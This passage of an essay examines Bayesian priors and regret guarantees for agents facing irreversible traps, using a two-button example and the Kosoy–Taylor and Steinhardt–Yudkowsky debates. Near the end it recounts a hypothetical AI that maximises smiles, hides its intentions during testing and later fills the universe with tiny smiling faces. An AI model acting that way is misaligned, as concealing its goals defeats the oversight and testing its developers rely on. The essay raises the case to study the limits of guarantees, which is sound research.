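Jessica doubted that people could explore their current layer fully, since that would include starting nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. Kosoy replied that, under the assumption, earlier layers have already taught people not to do this. But Kosoy also worried that assuming knowledge always arrives in time may just mean assuming that the prior is learnable. Similarly, any learnable class has some policy that avoids its traps, namely the policy that learns it. The assumption needs a further restriction to add anything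 to learnability, for example that a simple policy can avoid the traps.

### The optimistic prior

The formula that Kosoy tentatively proposed in the nuclear-war discussion turns an ordinary prior ξ₀ into an optimistic one, ξ, by penalising environments in which the agent would have high regret. The new prior satisfies

ξ(μ) = ξ₀(μ) · e^(−β·Reg(π_ξ, μ)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy π_ξ is the Bayes-optimal policy for ξ with some randomness added. This is a fixed-point equation, since the prior determines the policy and the policy's regrets determine the prior. A larger β means more optimism that the agent can learn its environment, and the amount of randomness reflects optimism that it can afford some errors.

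If the agent can learn safely, its regret is close to 0 in every environment and the prior hardly changes. This happens in the two-button problem with a label the agent can read many times. The equation mainly reduces the probability of traps the agent would have no warning of.

Without a label or a "stay" option, the result is less reassuring. Suppose ξ₀ gives X a probability of 0.7, β is 5, and the agent nearly always presses the button that looks better. If it presses A, its regret is about 0 in X and 1 in Y, so the formula multiplies the odds of X by e⁵, or about 148. The probability of X rises to 0.997, which makes A look even better.

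But there is a second solution. If the agent presses B, the formula divides the odds of X by 148 instead. The probability of X falls to about 0.015, so B looks better even though it was originally less likely to be safe. Kosoy suggested that it might be necessary to keep only some of the solutions. Even the better solution makes the agent 99.7% sure, without any new observations, that a button is safe when the original prior gave it a 30% chance of being fatal.

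Jessica called the proposal a hack. It makes the agent assume that the world is kind to it in some magical way, instead of in the particular ways that we have reason to expect. She compared this to assuming that things somehow end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity. In place of general optimism, she listed features of our world that help agents avoid traps:

- The laws of physics are the same everywhere and act locally.
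- The predictable effects of an action usually fade with time and distance.
- When a small change does have large, predictable effects, as in a computer, some agent has often designed the system and understands it.
- Small things can serve as models of large ones, as a city can for a nation.
- Nearby agents with similar interests, such as parents, often help.

She said that she had no elegant theory that combined them.

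Kosoy found these principles reasonable and thought that evolution should produce a prior that roughly summarises real physics. Such a prior would be simple enough for evolution to find, would give the true environment a high probability, and would be approximately learnable. Kosoy also used history to defend some optimism. Early experimenters with electricity and chemistry didn't know enough to rule out destroying the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. Physicists were later able to worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere only because they knew enough to identify a specific danger.

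Kosoy interpreted several of Jessica's features as a claim that the world is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole, as long as no one applies too much "optimization power", meaning roughly the ability to push the world far from its usual course. This claim is more specific than the optimistic prior, and people can check parts of it against physics and history. But it is least reassuring about very capable agents, which are the most likely to exceed that limit. Jessica thought the research worthwhile, but objected to treating an algorithm as safe to run in our world if it can handle only favourable worlds.

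## Does a guarantee relative to a prior say more than its assumptions?

In the two-button problem with no label and no "stay" option, a designer who gives world X a probability of 0.7 can prove that the Bayes-optimal agent presses A and has a Bayesian regret of 0.3. Both results follow from the 0.7 alone, because the agent presses the button more likely to be right and its regret is the probability of the other world.

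A second designer gives X a probability of 0.3, so that designer's agent presses B, and its Bayesian regret is also 0.3. The two agents have the same guarantee, yet one of them is certain to end in hell. Neither agent can observe anything before the press that would change its choice, and anything it observes afterward comes too late.

The designer wants to know which button is safe, but on that question the guarantee contains only the designer's own opinion, which no data can correct. This objection is narrower than saying that the guarantee follows from its assumptions, which is true of every theorem. With the bird's levers, designers who start from opposite non-dogmatic priors also get guarantees of low regret, but their birds end up on the same lever because data can correct the priors.

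Steinhardt (2014), in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, describes the Bayesian position as a guarantee that no other method does better, assuming the data came from the prior. He objects that this assumption rarely holds, yet Bayesian methods often work well anyway, so they must rely on some weaker assumption that nobody has stated. For a countable learnable class, the weaker assumption is that the prior gives the true environment a positive probability, but an earlier section showed that this is not enough in the two-button example.

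A designer might instead assume that people always learn about a danger before they meet it. Kosoy doubts that this says more than "the prior is learnable", partly because learnability is a property of a whole class of environments. X alone is learnable and so is Y alone, so whether the assumption holds depends on what else the designer considers possible, and no discovery about the actual world could show that it was false. An assumption such as "these labels are right 60% of the time" is better in this respect, because someone can check the labels.

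### Comparing algorithms that share a prior

A Bayesian guarantee can still be useful for choosing between algorithms. In the one-button problem, where the button was good with probability 0.05, waiting had a regret of 0.02 and posterior sampling had a regret of up to 0.57. Both started from the same prior, so the gap comes from the algorithms. The comparison is useful even when a choice is irreversible, because posterior sampling does badly under the designer's own prior, whether or not that prior is right.

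But the ranking is only as good as the prior. If the button is good with probability 0.95, waiting has a regret of 0.38, while posterior sampling soon presses the button and has a regret of about 0.03. Over a long horizon, the two have equal regret when that probability equals the safe income, 0.6.

A few comparisons hold under every prior. With a safe option that gives a reward of 0.6, tossing a coin between the two buttons has a regret of 0.5 in both worlds and staying has a regret of 0.4 in both, so staying is better under every prior. Steinhardt describes a general result of this kind, the complete class theorem: for every non-Bayesian method, some Bayesian method does at least as well in every possible world. Here the theorem rules out the toss but leaves pressing A, pressing B and staying, each of which is best under some prior. Steinhardt compares Bayesian methods to local optima,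 many of which may be terrible, and complains that the theorem doesn't help choose among them. Without the safe option, the theorem doesn't rule out the toss either, because the toss is Bayes-optimal at p = 1/2.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who debated the essay with Steinhardt in the comments, defended Bayesianism as a theory of knowledge rather than a set of algorithms. He would reject a theory if it gave wrong answers even to someone with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. This is a reasonable test of a theory, but a designer facing the two buttons doesn't have well-calibrated prior knowledge.

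### Consequences the designer did not put in

A prior can also have consequences that its designer never thought of. Suppose a label shows the good button 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each reading takes one step and earns nothing, and the designer starts from even odds. The Bayes-optimal agent reads until one button is ahead by some number m of readings, then presses it.

A lead of m leaves a chance of error of 1/(1+4ᵐ) and takes slightly under m/0.6 readings on average. Each reading costs about 1−γ. Adding the chance of error to the cost of reading and choosing the best m gives:

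| γ | Lead at which the agent presses | Average number of readings | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 0.9999 | 7 | 12 | 0.0012 |
| 0.999999 | 10 | 17 | 0.00002 |

The designer supplied the starting odds, the reliability of the label and γ, and the calculation produced a new rule, "wait for a lead of seven". The rule hardly depends on the prior, since starting from 0.7 instead of 0.5 changes the required lead by at most one. This reply to the charge holds even though the final press is irreversible, but it requires something safe to learn from before pressing. Without the label, the calculation yields only "press the likelier button", which the designer already knew.

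Working out a prior's consequences is also a way to test it. Steinhardt points out that it can be very hard to understand how a prior behaves. In Kosoy's example of Bayesian paranoia, an agent never lifts its left arm. Someone who calculates this before switching the agent on has a good reason to change the prior first. In the bare two-button problem, however, the calculation gives no surprising result that could prompt such a change.

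### Priors that match real frequencies

If a factory wires 70% of its machines as X, the figure of 0.3 is a prediction about frequency. Among 1,000 agents that each press A on a new machine, about 300 will end up in hell, usually between 270 and 330. The prediction fails if only 30% of the machines are really X, in which case about 14 of the first 20 agents will end up in hell. Under the designer's prior, 14 or more would do so in only about one in 4,000 such trials, so the designer would have strong evidence of a mistake and could make the remaining agents press B.

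Each agent here makes one irreversible choice, but the designer makes many, so the guarantee has empirical content as long as the machines are wired separately. If all 1,000 machines share the same unknown wiring and all the agents press at once, either every agent succeeds or every agent is ruined. The average regret under the prior is still 0.3, but the designer can no longer use it to predict how many agents will fail. Running many copies of a policy therefore helps with hazards that vary from case to case, but much less with a single unknown fact that affects everyone, such as whether a new gas destroys the ozone layer.

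Evolution can produce a good prior even when the wiring is the same for everyone, if each lineage's press affects only that lineage. Suppose half of the lineages press A and half press B. After one generation, every surviving lineage presses the right button, although no individual has learned anything. Jessica Taylor, who raised the nuclear-war example in the comments on Kosoy's 2018 programme, listed this among the features of our world that help agents avoid traps. Many copies of an agent can try different strategies, and the successful ones can take over the resources of those that fail. But half of the lineages die out in the process, and it can't work if the first press decides the outcome for everyone.

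### When the prior is wrong

The last of the four replies is that a wrong prior does limited damage. As an earlier section showed, even with traps the average loss is at most 2d, where d is the distance between the assumed and true distributions. If the factory's designer assumes 0.7 and is off by at most 0.05, pressing A has regret between 0.25 and 0.35.

For a hazard that arises once, that bound is usually too large to help, and the designer also needs a value for d. In a factory, the designer can estimate it from a sample of machines. For a danger that nobody has met, the claim that the prior is within 0.05 of the truth is another assumption of the same kind as the prior.

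### A fixed prior, or success that is no coincidence

In the comments on Kosoy's programme, Kosoy and Taylor argued about whether to accept this dependence. Kosoy challenged Taylor with the two buttons and a one-minute limit, after which the agent goes to hell anyway. No learnable class contains both X and Y, so Kosoy asked what assumption would rule out one or both of them.

Taylor answered that we shouldn't rule out either. She would give up optimality across environments and maximise expected utility under a fixed prior, more or less as AIXI does. In her view, asymptotic optimality suits bounded optimisation problems but not steering a civilisation. She thought learning theory might help people choose a prior, but did not expect it to produce an algorithm that anyone would be happy to trust with big decisions.

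Kosoy agreed that one could drop regret bounds and ask only that an agent approach Bayes-optimality, but thought this was the wrong way to go for two main reasons. The first was that approaching Bayes-optimality seems computationally feasible for some learnable classes, for example by posterior sampling, but probably not in general. Kosoy had no proof of this.

The second reason was that a theory of intelligence should explain why intelligent agents succeed in our world. Intelligent animals outcompete animals that run on instinct, and human intelligence evolved in a fairly narrow environment but turned out to work far outside it. This is easier to understand if intelligence works in most environments than if it is only good on average over some enormous collection of them. Kosoy argued that a theory that treats an agent's success in our world as a coincidence has left out part of what intelligence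 is. People worry about a hostile AI because it would be dangerous in this universe, not merely in most imaginable ones.

Taylor replied that evolution removes the coincidence. It tries many priors, there are many simple ones to try, and animals with bad ones die out. She granted that Bayesianism can't prove that some simple prior does well in our universe, and that this fact needs explaining. An agent with unlimited computing power could start out with the laws of physics if they are simple enough, but she knew of no similar argument for agents with limited computing power.

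Taylor's position is more useful for an agent that has to press a button within a minute. The agent still faces the panel if we exclude X and Y from the class, and it has no basis for choosing if it regards both worlds as impossible. Kosoy asks why anyone should expect the agent's prior to be good, and fixing a prior doesn't answer that.

Kosoy later made the stronger claim that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that goes to 0 under some natural prior. The claim is meant to cover deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, although nobody can yet describe the right prior or how fast the regret goes to 0. As a possible starting point, Kosoy cited work by Allen-Zhu and colleagues on what three-layer networks can learn. Yudkowsky had expressed a similar view in his debate with Steinhardt, saying that when a non-Bayesian algorithm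 works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why.

Kosoy's claim excludes a good deal, but almost entirely because of the word "natural". Without that word, the claim would be easy to satisfy, because some prior suits every algorithm. If a prior puts all its probability on a world that gives reward 1 whatever the agent does, even an agent that acts at random has no regret. Over a countable class, Bayesian regret goes to 0 under a non-dogmatic prior only if the algorithm learns every environment in the class. The natural prior for a reasonable algorithm therefore can't cover both X and Y, and the claim doesn't constrain what the agent does if it meets the two buttons.

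Kosoy has written elsewhere that, for priors with traps, the only obvious natural requirement is to approximate Bayes-optimality, and that the central question is which approximations are tractable. Taylor's recommendation was close to this. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes the programme as similar in spirit to the 2018 version, with new results and research directions.

### Being certain of reaching the truth

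Philosophers have a related dispute about prediction, where no action can do any harm. By a theorem of Paul Lévy, a Bayesian who watches an endless stream of data gives probability 1 to eventually reaching the truth about any question that the whole stream would settle. Gordon Belot objected in 2013 that this certainty is arrogant, because on some questions the agent would fail on most streams. Zaffora Blando (2024) examines his objection in *Pride and Probability*.

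"Most" here has a topological meaning that doesn't depend on a prior. A set of streams is nowhere dense if, whatever has happened so far, the next few observations could rule the set out. A countable union of such sets counts as small, and its complement counts as typical. This can disagree with probability. The streams in which a fair coin lands heads half the time in the long run form a small set, yet that set has probability 1.

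Suppose an agent is trying to tell whether a stream of 0s and 1s eventually becomes all 0s. It gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin that flips forever and 1/2 to a fair coin that stops at a random step, after which only 0s appear. Each possible stopping step is half as likely as the one before. A 1 on step n makes the agent almost sure that the coin hasn't stopped, and it then takes about n zeros in a row to bring its belief that the coin has stopped back to 1/2. If the stream contains infinitely many 1s, each followed by enough 0s to bring that belief above 1/2, the agent will repeatedly think the stream has probably become all 0s, although it never does.

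Streams on which the agent wavers forever like this are typical in Belot's sense. After any finite start, some continuation raises the belief above 1/2 and another lowers it below 1/2, so the streams that cross only finitely many times form a small set. Yet the agent assigns a total probability of 0 to the streams on which it wavers forever.

Several replies change the Bayesian framework. Huttegger proposes ignoring distinctions that only infinitely many observations could reveal. Weatherson recommends using sets of probabilities instead of a single one. Elga, and also Nielsen and Stewart, suggest dropping the rule that probabilities add up over infinitely many separate events. Zaffora Blando keeps the framework and asks when the problem arises. For several kinds of question that are close to continuous, roughly those where a small part of the data nearly settles the answer, success is typical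 in both senses. But every sufficiently complex class of questions contains some for which it isn't. Lévy's theorem shows that a coherent Bayesian can't doubt that learning from experience will work. As Zaffora Blando stresses, it doesn't guarantee success from an outsider's point of view.

Belot's charge applies most directly when Bayesian regret goes to 0. In the earlier lamp example, the prior gives an endless run of red probability 0, so the policy's total failure in that case does not affect its Bayesian regret.

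The agent in the two-button problem isn't overconfident in this way, since it gives itself a 30% chance of ruin. It also learns the truth quickly, because a single press reveals which world it is in. An agent in hell has fully converged to the truth. So even a guarantee of reaching the truth that satisfied Belot would not prevent permanent mistakes. An agent that avoids them by staying forever gets the same stream in both worlds and never learns which one it is in.

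### Treating the prior as luck

In *Lucky Ockham*, the statistician Peter Grünwald offers a different way to understand a prior. He considers two Dutch weather forecasters who each announce a probability of rain every day. We know nothing about the weather and want to predict almost as well as whichever forecaster turns out to be better. Each day's score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% has a loss of 1 bit.

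One solution is to give each forecaster θ a prior weight W(θ) and predict with the Bayesian mixture. The probability that the mixture gives to any sequence of days is a sum that includes W(θ) times the probability θ gives to it, so it is at least as large as that one term. Taking negative logarithms gives

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of θ + log(1/W(θ)).

This bound holds for every forecaster and every possible sequence of weather, without assuming that either forecaster is right or that the weather is random. A designer who was lucky enough to give the best forecaster a high weight gets a strong bound, while a low weight gives a weaker bound that is still true. Grünwald calls the subjective part of such methods "luckiness" instead of belief, because a designer can favour a hypothesis that would be useful without thinking it likely.

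This seems to answer the charge of restating assumptions, because the guarantee holds even when the designer guessed wrong. It answers it well for prediction, where the penalty for bad luck is a fixed number of bits that the learner pays off over time. For a permanent choice, there is no time in which to pay it off:

| Prior weight of the truth | Total penalty in forecasting | Penalty per day over 10,000 days | Regret in the bare two-button problem |
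|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 bits | 0.00005 bits | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 bits | 0.0002 bits | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.0007 bits | 1 |
| One in a million | 20 bits | 0.002 bits | 1 |

The forecasting proof works because a bad prediction on Monday doesn't affect Tuesday's weather. The learner sees how well every forecaster would have done, including those it ignored, and can shift weight to the better ones. An agent that has made an irreversible mistake also learns which advice was right, but it can no longer follow it.

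We can still write down a luckiness bound for the buttons. Suppose the agent presses A with probability W(X) and B with probability W(Y). Then its regret in each world is exactly

1 − W(that world).

This is true in both worlds, whatever the designer believes. At a weight of 0.99 it gives a regret of 0.01, and at a weight of 0.01 it gives 0.99, which is hardly better than no guarantee. The designer can choose which world gets the good guarantee, but the two regrets add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

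Luckiness therefore changes what the designer claims without making the agent any safer. The designer now claims that the agent will do well if A is the good button, rather than that A is probably the good button. The new claim is certainly true, but it leaves open whether A is the good button, and the agent's safety depends on that.

### Guarantees without a prior

Steinhardt prefers online learning, which makes no assumption about how the data arise. In his example, someone bets on horse races after seeing how everyone else has bet. After a relatively small number of races, this person is sure to have done almost as well as the best of the others, even if there are a billion of them. If each bet loses between 0 and 1, about 1,040 races are enough to reduce the average shortfall to 0.1, by a standard bound.

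The guarantee compares the bettor with others who face the same races. It assumes that no single race can end the betting and that earlier bets don't change later races. With the two buttons, the guarantee fails the way episodic regret does without resets, because an agent already in hell has almost no further regret.

Yudkowsky raised a version of this objection, which he called the Context Change Problem. Suppose an AI maximises smiles, and in every test so far it has done this by making people happy. Once it is clever enough, it hides its intentions until it has the technology to fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. A guarantee based on its past behaviour would have looked excellent until then.

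Steinhardt doubted that an agent with roughly human intelligence would be so easily confused by a change of context, though another commenter replied that people often are. He also denied that being Bayesian solves the problem, and remarked that without any assumptions, moving a speck of dust might blow up the universe. For any program that describes the world, a slightly longer program behaves identically up to the agent's next decision and then gives the agent an enormous loss. A prior that favours short programs gives a program that is 20 bits longer about a millionth of the weight. That is small enough for the agent to ignore in most decisions, but it is not evidence that the longer program is false.

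Both nevertheless sketched much the same remedy. Yudkowsky imagined a Bayesian AI that asks its programmers when it is unsure what they want, perhaps after calculating the value of the answer. Steinhardt would add a "query programmer" action to an online learner, with a small fixed penalty such as 0.001. On the bare two-button problem, an agent that could get a reliable answer for that penalty should ask whenever the less likely world has a probability above 0.001. At p = 0.7, asking cuts its regret from 0.3 to 0.001.

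At p = 0.9995, the same agent presses A without asking, and is ruined if the world is Y. Steinhardt considered it an important open question which assumptions would justify confidence about actions with such abrupt effects. He thought Bayesian thinking distracts people from this question, because giving the danger a low prior probability makes the problem look mostly solved.
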